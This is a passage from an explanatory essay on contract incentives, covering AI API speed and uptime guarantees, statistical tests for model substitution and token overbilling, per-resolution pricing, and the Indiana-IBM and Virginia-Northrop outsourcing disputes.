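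Some providers do promise speed, measured in tokens per second. For clients that reserve capacity, Google's target is 60 tokens a second for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 110 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google compares the median request in each five-minute interval with the target, and owes a credit if the model falls short in more than 1% of intervals. Up to half the requests in an interval can therefore be very slow without costing Google anything. Google also starts timing at the first token after the model has finished reasoning, so even a minute of reasoning would not count against the target.

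A contract that measures speed but not quality raises the problem of measured and unmeasured work again. Smaller models are generally faster and cheaper to run, so a speed target doesn't encourage the provider to use a larger model and may discourage it.

The promises also tend to be weaker for newer models.

- OpenAI lists a speed commitment for GPT-5.6 and earlier models but none for GPT-6 and later ones.
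- Google's speed targets cover only the Gemini 2.5 family.
- Anthropic's discontinued tier doesn't support many of its recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5.
- In May 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* promised 99.5% uptime for every model it covered. The June version lowers this to 95% for models that Google designates for shorter availability.

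With a 95% commitment, Google appears to owe nothing until a model has been down for 36 hours in a month, after which the credit is 50%. Newer models may be harder to run reliably, and a provider that doesn't yet know the demand for a model can't safely promise much. Clients who buy the latest models therefore carry more of the risk themselves. AWS is similarly cautious in *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025), which offers reserved capacity with a target of 99.5%, lower than the 99.9% at which Bedrock's ordinary credits begin.

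Large clients can get better terms. OpenAI's *Fast mode* says that "eligible Enterprise agreements" may include credits for slow service on GPT-5.6 and earlier models. In a forum thread, *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, one customer asked how to measure the speed that OpenAI had promised. An OpenAI employee replied that such commitments were typically limited to larger customers, and that the company was building a dashboard for them. For other customers, OpenAI's help page *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?* says that the company "will be publishing SLAs".

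OpenAI has one term that deals well with a drop in quality. If a client's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may process some of its Fast requests at standard speed. It then charges the standard price, which is half the Fast price for GPT-5.6 Sol, and labels each response with the service level used. OpenAI can't secretly profit from the downgrade if the label is accurate. Clients get no such label for how much care or computing went into an answer.

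### Testing which model answers

A client can see downtime, but it may never notice that it is getting answers from a cheaper model than the one it pays for. None of the credits above would compensate it for this substitution.

In 2024, the researchers Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin devised a test for this and called it model equality testing. It works for models whose weights, the numbers that define the model, are public:

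1. Run the genuine model on a set of prompts and collect several answers to each.
2. Send the same prompts to the provider and collect its answers.
3. Measure how far apart the two collections are, and compare that with the gap that chance alone would produce if both came from the same model.

The third step is necessary because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model around three times in four.

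The researchers then ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints, each offering one provider's version of one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of the published weights. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate, only one or two would differ by chance.

The 11 providers did not necessarily cheat. Many providers store a model's weights with fewer digits, which saves memory and often changes the answers only slightly. Different software, a hidden instruction or a default setting can also change the wording. The test detects a difference, but it doesn't show whether the answers are worse or whether anybody meant to save money. The results date from summer 2024, and the providers may have changed what they serve since then.

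A provider could make cheating much harder to detect by swapping the model for only some requests. In 2025, Will Cai and colleagues found that tests based only on the text of the answers work poorly in this case. If the provider swaps one request in ten, the average difference is a tenth as large as if it swapped them all, and a client needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect it. Tests are stronger when the client can see the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, but providers don't always reveal them. Cai and colleagues also considered secure hardware that can certify which model it is running, which would replace the statistical tests but needs the provider's cooperation.

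The evidence of deception is stronger for unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 audit, examined "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models, often for clients who cannot buy from the developer directly. The audit identified 17 such services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested three closely. In about 46% of the identification tests, the answers did not match the advertised model. Test errors, or resellers using a different version of the same model, seem unlikely to explain so many mismatches.

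We can't infer much about Amazon or Microsoft from three resellers, because the two large companies have far more to lose from being caught. The audits therefore give a large provider's clients only limited grounds to suspect substitution, though these clients also have few ways to rule it out. Closed models are the hardest to check, since outsiders have no genuine copy for comparison. Paying for measured quality avoids part of the difficulty, because the client no longer has to prove a substitution.

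### Counting tokens

A client that pays per token also relies on the provider's count, which is hard to check because a model can produce the same text with different tokens. For example, it might produce "generators" as one token or as two, "gener" and "ators". The client sees the same word either way, but a provider that reports two tokens gets paid twice as much for it.

Ander Artola Velasco and colleagues showed in 2025 that a provider can inflate its count in this way without raising suspicion, and proposed charging per character instead. The client can count characters itself, and the total doesn't depend on how the model divided the words. They didn't show that any provider was inflating its count.

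Reasoning models give providers a simpler opportunity to overcharge. Providers usually charge for the tokens a model generates while it reasons but may show the client only a summary of them or nothing. If an answer contains 200 visible tokens and the bill lists 2,200, the client can't verify the other 2,000. Guoheng Sun and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the provider create a digital fingerprint of each hidden token, so that an auditor could check the total without reading the reasoning. This check could confirm the number of tokens but not whether the model needed that many.

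A client's token count can also differ from the bill even when the provider has billed honestly. Hidden instructions and formatting markers use tokens too, and a client that counts with an outdated program will get a different total.

### Paying for each resolved case

Some sellers charge for results instead of tokens. In 2023, the customer-service software company Intercom began charging 99 cents for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolved. Salesforce took a middle course when it launched Agentforce in 2024, charging $2 per conversation whether or not the agent solved the problem.

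Charging per resolved case shifts two risks to the seller, which bears the cost of long conversations and earns nothing for failures. The effect depends on what counts as resolved. Intercom counted a case if the customer said the answer had helped or left without asking for more help, which doesn't distinguish customers who gave up in frustration from those who were satisfied.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a shop in a month. The AI agent helps 500, 100 give up, and 400 ask for a person. The shop pays $594 for 600 resolutions, including $99 for the 100 customers who gave up without getting help. The seller would earn more by making the button for human help harder to find. If that led another 100 customers to give up, the bill would rise to $693 while the service got worse.

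The shop can protect itself by refusing to count a case as resolved if the same customer returns within a week, and by keeping control of the button. It could also survey a random sample of customers who left. If the survey found that one in six "resolved" cases had failed, as in this example, the shop would know it was paying about $1.19 per success.

Most published resolution rates come from the companies that sell the agents, and a high rate may only mean that the questions were easy. To find out whether the pricing improves service, researchers would have to compare similar clients who pay for the same agent in different ways.

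### Reserving computing capacity

In contracts for computing capacity, the provider also takes a large risk, because it has to buy chips whose cost takes years to recover. If the client can leave at any time, the provider might never recover it.

The usual answer is a minimum payment. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* describes a small version, in which a client reserves a fixed amount of use per minute. A reservation of $2 a minute costs $86,400 over 30 days. Unused capacity doesn't carry over, so a client that uses $1 worth in one minute and $2.75 worth in the next pays $2 for each minute, plus 75 cents for the excess.

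CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips, applies the same principle on a much larger scale. According to the prospectus for its 2025 stock-market listing, 96% of its 2024 revenue came from *take-or-pay* contracts, under which the client must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Clients typically paid 15% to 25% of a contract's value in advance. In one of these contracts, OpenAI committed to pay CoreWeave up to $11.9 billion through October 2030.

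A minimum payment gives the provider the confidence to build, but it weakens the client's best threat, which is to leave. The client therefore needs protection from other terms, especially those covering late delivery. In the autumn of 2025, a developer fell behind on a data centre it was building for CoreWeave. The affected client agreed to a later schedule and extended the contract, so CoreWeave expected to keep the contract's full value.

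The delay then postponed CoreWeave's revenue rather than eliminating it. Suppose a contract is worth $1 billion a year for five years and delivery slips by three months. If the end date stays fixed, the provider loses $250 million. If the end date also moves back three months, the provider loses only the interest on the late payments, about $12 million on each year's revenue at a rate of 5%. A fixed end date therefore gives the provider a much stronger reason to deliver on time. A client may still prefer to move the end date when the builder caused the delay and every other provider is sold out, since cancelling would leave it with no chips.

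## Two government contracts that ended in dispute

CoreWeave's client accepted a late data centre in return for a longer contract, but two American states that outsourced large computer systems ended up in court. Their contracts are unusually well documented because of the lawsuits and official audits. Indiana hired IBM in 2006 to run its system for deciding who qualifies for welfare benefits. Virginia hired the defence company Northrop Grumman in 2005 to run its computers and networks.

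These contracts are known because they failed, so they can't show how often penalties work. For example, both limited how much the provider could be made to pay. But if 80% of all outsourcing contracts have such limits, about 80% of those that end in court will have them too, even if the limits do no harm. The two cases are more useful for showing how ordinary terms work once the two sides disagree about them.

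### Indiana's welfare system

Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, had called the state's welfare system the worst in America. His government planned to replace most meetings with local caseworkers with a website and call centres. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), IBM agreed to build and run the new system for ten years for $1.3 billion. The contract had more than 160 pages and 44 attachments, and tied money to four kinds of result:

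- *Service levels* measured how accurately IBM processed applications, with penalties and bonuses.
- *Key performance indicators* covered other things that mattered to the state and to applicants, such as timeliness, with penalties only.
- *Critical transition milestones* carried penalties if IBM introduced the system late.
- *Federal penalties* covered fines from the national government.

The accuracy measures were to start only once the new system was running in all 92 counties. The system reached 59, so the measures never took effect, although the two sides agreed to start some of the performance indicators early. The provider therefore had weaker incentives during the rollout, when mistakes were most likely, than it would have had during the routine work that was supposed to follow.

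In the first 12 counties, callers waited too long and IBM processed applications late, but the state still approved the expansion to more counties. Then a recession more than doubled unemployment, floods hit the state, and a new health insurance programme attracted far more applicants than officials had forecast. The state added to IBM's work 11 times. In October 2008, a senior official still gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey.

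Five months later, a new head of the welfare agency sent IBM a list of 36 problems. IBM agreed to a plan to correct them, but application processing was no more timely by September 2009. The state now wanted to move decisions back to local offices, and the two sides couldn't agree on a price for the change. In October, the state announced that it was ending the contract, less than three years after signing it.

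### Whether a penalty buys the right to miss a target

The state could end the contract for any reason, but it avoided some fees by ending it because of IBM's failures. To end it on those grounds, the state had to show a *material* breach, one serious enough to justify ending the deal. Under the contract, several small breaches could together count as a material breach if they were material "considering this Agreement as a whole".

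In 2012, after a six-week trial, a judge accepted that IBM had consistently missed its timeliness targets but found no material breach. One reason was that IBM had paid *liquidated damages*, sums the parties fix in advance as an estimate of the harm. The judge treated these payments as an alternative to meeting the targets, much as the parents in Haifa seem to have treated the fine as the price of picking up their children late.

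Two higher courts disagreed with the trial court, for different reasons. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court*, the state's Court of Appeals decided in 2014 that the essence of the deal was serving poor people in line with federal law, and that IBM's failures undermined it. The Indiana Supreme Court instead applied the test in the contract. Under the contract, liquidated damages did not limit the state's right to leave, so IBM could not keep missing its targets simply by paying them. The court also counted the state's dissatisfaction, because the contract listed it among eight standards of performance and IBM executives had admitted that the dissatisfaction was reasonable.

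IBM therefore lost a fixed sum for each timeliness target it missed, and would lose the contract if it missed enough of them. But nobody could say in advance how many misses were enough. The contract had paid IBM about $437 million and could have brought in about $860 million more. The table shows how much money was at stake, in millions of dollars.

| Item | 2012 trial judgment | Later judgment, after the breach ruling |
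|---|---|---|
| To IBM, for subcontracts the state took over | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| To IBM, for equipment the state kept | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| To IBM, for costs of closing the contract early | 2.6 | 0 |
| To IBM, interest up to the judgment | 10.6 | 0 |
| To the state, damages | 0 | 127.7 |
| Net result | 62.7 to IBM | 78.2 to the state |

The exact net sum in the Indiana Supreme Court's *IBM v. State* (2019) was $78,178,109. The different view of what was material therefore changed the outcome by about $141 million. A provider that had thought the two outcomes equally likely would have had an expected loss in court of less than $8 million, on top of the lost business. When the threshold is this vague, the prospect of losing future fees may motivate a provider more than the prospect of damages.

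The contract also capped direct damages at $125 million, a form of limited liability. In a 2019 dissent, one Indiana Supreme Court judge argued that the extra cost of the replacement system shouldn't count as direct damages. Eleven years after the state ended the contract, the parties were still arguing about interest before the Indiana Court of Appeals (2020).

### Excuses that nobody reported in time

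IBM blamed some of its failures on the state, which it said had designed a flawed system by removing face-to-face meetings and had then kept adding work. IBM's objection to the design failed because it had agreed to implement that system. For the health programme, the Supreme Court did not accept the extra applications as an excuse because IBM had already received more money for them.

The recession and the floods were better excuses under the informativeness principle, since neither is evidence of how hard IBM worked. The contract let IBM request changes because of the recession and give formal notice that flooding prevented it from doing its work. IBM did neither, so the court ignored both events, even though the two sides had agreed to pause the expansion during the floods.

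A notice requirement makes the provider report a problem while the client can still respond, for example by postponing the next region, and makes it harder for the provider to invent an excuse after missing a target. But it also means the provider has to file formal complaints against a client it wants to please. In Indiana, officials publicly praised the project while its problems grew, which gave both sides a reason to avoid a confrontation.

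### Virginia's computers and networks

In November 2005, Virginia signed a ten-year, $2 billion contract with Northrop Grumman to modernise and then run the computers, email and networks of more than 70 agencies. Northrop Grumman invested over $270 million and owned the new equipment. The Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) managed the contract for the state. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which reviews state agencies for Virginia's legislature, describes these terms in its audit *Review of Information Technology Services in Virginia* (2010).

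The contract set 193 performance measures, and the consequences of failure varied greatly.

| What happened | What the contract allowed |
|---|---|
| Northrop missed service targets | Penalties of up to 10% of the month's fees |
| It missed one of 14 critical deadlines | A penalty of up to 20% of the related payment, offset by credits for early work |
| It missed one of 60 other deadlines | Full payment |
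| Its service was poor in general | No specific penalty |
| It defaulted on the whole contract | The state could leave without an exit fee |

Monthly invoices were about $14 million in early 2009, so Northrop could lose at most about $1.4 million a month for missing service targets. VITA couldn't use all the service measures. In September 2009, they covered 69% of services on average, and only 12% of security patches and antivirus updates, according to an earlier JLARC briefing, *Review of Information Technology Services in Virginia* (2009). Northrop argued that the measures should apply only after it had finished modernising a service. Under that reading, a provider that was late to modernise a service would also avoid penalties for poor service until it finished. Northrop also reported its own results, and VITA found errors in them.

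The deadlines became less binding when VITA began to extend them. It moved 31 of the 74, and Northrop still missed 16 of these or other extended dates. JLARC also found that Northrop earned credits for finishing some tasks after the original date but before the new one. These credits were enough to cancel its penalties for other late work.

Even a large penalty may not make a provider finish on time if it expects extensions. Suppose finishing on time costs an extra 60 and the penalty for being late is 100. A provider that is sure it would have to pay the penalty will finish on time. If it thinks there is an even chance of an extension, the expected penalty is only 50, so it will be late. It has more reason to be late if it might also receive a credit after an extension.

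### A prison without telephones

An incident in September 2009 shows how closely effort can follow a threshold. A prison lost its incoming phone service and called Northrop's help desk at 4 a.m. The help desk appears to have judged the urgency by the 30 to 40 employees affected, not the 1,000 prisoners they guarded, and gave the fault a rating that allowed 18 hours for a response. At 10:30, the prison asked why the phones still weren't working. Northrop raised the rating, and the phones were working within an hour.

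Under the first rating, Northrop could have left the phones dead until 10 p.m. without missing its target. Prison staff bore all the risk of waiting. A better measure would have counted the people who depended on the service, but its designers would have had to anticipate cases like a prison. The help desk may also have misunderstood the call, so the case is not proof that Northrop delayed on purpose.

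A contractual penalty has little effect if the client's own leaders will not impose it. VITA tried to penalise poor service in general by withholding money. It had withheld $16.3 million by the end of 2009, and later repaid $6.7 million of that. Its staff wanted to withhold another $2.6 million from each monthly invoice, but two members of the board that supervised VITA refused. The board also rejected returning a whole invoice unpaid, which was easier to defend legally.

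Stronger penalties might not have solved the biggest problem, which was planning, because they can make a provider try harder but can't quickly give it skills it lacks. JLARC blamed Northrop's poor planning for most of the delay, and outside reviewers had criticised its schedules for years. When Virginia chose its supplier, it gave experience of comparable work a weight of 2, compared with 10 for economic development. Northrop won with 344 points, ahead of IBM with 314. IBM had more experience, though Indiana's contract suggests that experience would not have guaranteed success.

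### Who had to know what the agencies needed

Northrop blamed VITA for some of the delay, saying VITA had given it an inaccurate list of equipment, restricted its contact with the agencies and failed to say when each agency could not tolerate disruption. VITA replied that Northrop knew the list was unreliable and had agreed to take over day-to-day relations with the agencies. In a response quoted in Government Technology's *Audit Report Criticizes Massive*, Northrop said the auditors had given an unbalanced view of a shared responsibility.

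The contract favoured VITA on the first point. Northrop had confirmed before signing that it had enough access, and had promised not to seek higher fees because of later discoveries. But the agencies needed far more data storage than Northrop had assumed, with one estimate 1,200% higher. Northrop asked VITA to bear part of the risk it had accepted in the contract, and in 2009 the two sides discussed compromise amendments that would have cost the state perhaps $30–40 million a year.

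JLARC put only part of the blame on the company. VITA lacked a complete inventory and a clear picture of how agencies used their computers, and federal rules on data remained unresolved for years. A client can't easily penalise a provider for missing a target that depends on work by 70 other organisations. JLARC recommended that future contracts assign specific duties to the vendor, the contracting agency and every other agency.

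### Renegotiation and a large outage

The two sides signed new terms on 30 March 2010. Washington Technology's *How Virginia and Northrop saved a $2.4 billion contract* (2010) reports that the state wanted to settle every dispute at once and postpone any additional payments to Northrop until after the first ten years. The contract was extended from ten years to 13. Postponing payments can help a client because a provider still expecting money has more to lose if the client leaves. A longer contract reduces this benefit if leaving early is expensive.

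Five months later, on 25 August, a data storage system failed. The Washington Times (2011) reports that the failure affected 26 of the state's 89 agencies, and 16 reported financial losses. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Virginia's Continuing IT Outage Creates Political Fireworks*, the manufacturer said that no similar failure had occurred in more than a billion hours of use, which on its own suggests that the outage was bad luck.

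However, an outside audit blamed human error as well as the equipment, and said that Northrop had made matters worse by ignoring two standard industry practices, Graham reported in *System failure, human error to blame for state computer outage*. The auditors also criticised the state's role in managing risk. The informativeness principle would support a smaller penalty for the failed equipment than for the ignored practices, but only an investigation could tell the two causes apart.

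VITA had first spoken of a penalty of "at least $100,000". After the audit, Northrop agreed to a package worth about $4.7 million, according to Washington Technology's *Northrop agrees on $5M tab for computer outage* (2011). About $2.1 million was for better backup and monitoring, $750,000 was for technology that keeps copies of data, and the remaining $1.9 million was cash for the state. Northrop had also paid $250,000 for the audit. The cash for the state was only about 14% of a monthly invoice at the 2009 level, but the total package was far larger than VITA's first figure. Public anger and the governor's involvement probably did more to raise it than the contract's schedule of penalties.

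### The price of leaving

Virginia's threat to leave was weak because ending the contract for its own convenience in the 2010 financial year would have cost up to $399 million in fees, more than two years of invoices. With six years left on the contract, the state would have needed to gain about $5.5 million a month from a new supplier to justify the highest fee. Part of the fee was for equipment the state would have used, but the state would also have had to pay for the transition.

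The state could end the contract for default without paying a fee only if a court agreed that Northrop had defaulted. Otherwise, it would owe the full fee, so even with a 75% chance of winning, its expected cost was about $100 million. The manual describing how Northrop ran the services was also unfinished and three years late. This delay made Northrop harder to replace, because another company would have struggled to take over without the manual.

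Leaving the contract was cheaper for Indiana than for Virginia. Indiana had to pay $49.5 million, less than 4% of the contract's value, to take over IBM's subcontracts and keep equipment. It owed this even though IBM was at fault, because the state was getting something useful in return. Virginia's highest exit fee was about 20% of its original contract's value. This difference may help explain why Indiana left within three years while Virginia renegotiated, although the two services were also very different.

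By 2015, Virginia had begun planning to replace Northrop with several suppliers. Northrop sued in May 2017, claiming that the state had sabotaged an earlier settlement, according to Fox Business' *Company sues Virginia over alleged breaches in contract*. VITA (2017) countersued for $300 million and accused Northrop of holding the state's systems "hostage". In a later report to the governor, Nelson Moe, the state's chief information officer, said that the transition stalled until a court ordered Northrop to let the email system move.

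Virginia left in August 2018, ten months early, and the two sides settled that December, so no court decided who was right. Virginia paid $35.8 million and released $4.2 million that it had withheld. Northrop had claimed $72 million for the early exit, according to the Associated Press (2018). The state received none of the $300 million. The whole transition cost Virginia about $219 million, though Moe expected long-term savings of $114 million.

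Changing suppliers didn't fix the state's own weaknesses. Virginia Business' *State government not holding IT suppliers accountable for delays, study says* (2019) reports that the eight new suppliers had not completed 43% of their critical tasks and that VITA was not holding them to account. VITA then improved enforcement by changing its own behaviour rather than by finding more willing suppliers. By 2020, the share of performance requirements it enforced had risen from 30% to 97%, according to StateScoop.

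### What the contracts left out

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what should happen in every possible situation. Long contracts are always incomplete. Indiana's contract had a procedure for changes but no price for bringing back local offices, and Virginia's did not settle how many kinds of computer Northrop had to offer. When such a question comes up, the two sides have to bargain, and the result depends on what each can do if they fail to agree.

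Suppose a client has a new need, and meeting it is worth 100 to the client. The provider could meet it at a cost of 20, and a rival would charge 30. If the client can switch freely, the provider can charge no more than 30. If switching costs 60, the provider can charge up to 90, even though its work is no better, because the client has become more dependent on it. Economists call this *hold-up*.

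Expecting hold-up can also discourage useful preparation. Suppose an agency could spend 30 to adapt its software to the provider's equipment, which would create a gain of 50 once the two sides agree on further work. If the provider can bargain for half of that gain, the agency gets 25 and loses 5, so it doesn't adapt. Virginia's agencies had to modify hundreds of programs and were often reluctant, though they had other reasons, including tight budgets and fear of disruption.

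In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that ownership matters because the owner decides how to use an asset in situations the contract doesn't cover. Northrop's ownership of the equipment brought Virginia investment that the state couldn't afford, but it also strengthened the company's position in every later negotiation. The state could have kept more power by paying for the equipment, or by setting a price in advance at which it could buy each part.

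Renegotiation is still often better than holding both sides to a bad plan. Some of Virginia's extended deadlines were probably unrealistic from the start. But a provider may learn to expect relief whatever the cause of the delay. A contract can reduce this risk by stating which causes justify more time and by paying no early-completion credit unless the work meets the original date.

Court rulings influence these negotiations even when nobody sues. After the Indiana ruling, a provider in that state knows that paying penalties won't necessarily protect its contract, and that judges will use the contract's own definition of a serious breach. Both sides can then bargain with a better idea of what they would get in court. More precise definitions would help further, such as one that lets the client leave if the provider misses the same target in four months out of six. But a provider with three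 misses might then neglect everything else to avoid a fourth.

### Proposals for closer alignment

Because no contract can cover everything, Hart, the lawyer David Frydlinger and the researcher Kate Vitasek proposed *formal relational contracts* in 2019. These enforceable agreements set out common goals, principles such as honesty and fairness to guide the parties when something unexpected happens, and regular meetings to keep the two sides' interests aligned. The supporting evidence is mainly examples that went well, so it is biased towards success, whereas cases that went to court are biased towards failure.

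In its audit, JLARC warned of a "partnership trap", in which one side relies on the other's assurances instead of on written terms. Virginia and Northrop had called their arrangement a partnership, and each later accused the other of acting in its own interest. The auditors recommended clearer duties, payments tied to each task and escalating penalties. These recommendations are compatible with relational contracts, as long as the shared principles add to the specific terms and don't replace them.

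Indiana's contract had shared aims of this kind, including accurate and timely decisions for people who needed help. Under the contract, these aims could not add to IBM's obligations. The Supreme Court gave them weight only because other clauses gave them weight, including one under which IBM was measured by its efforts to help the state achieve them. Parties that want a statement of shared aims to affect behaviour therefore need to specify what happens when one side stops pursuing them.
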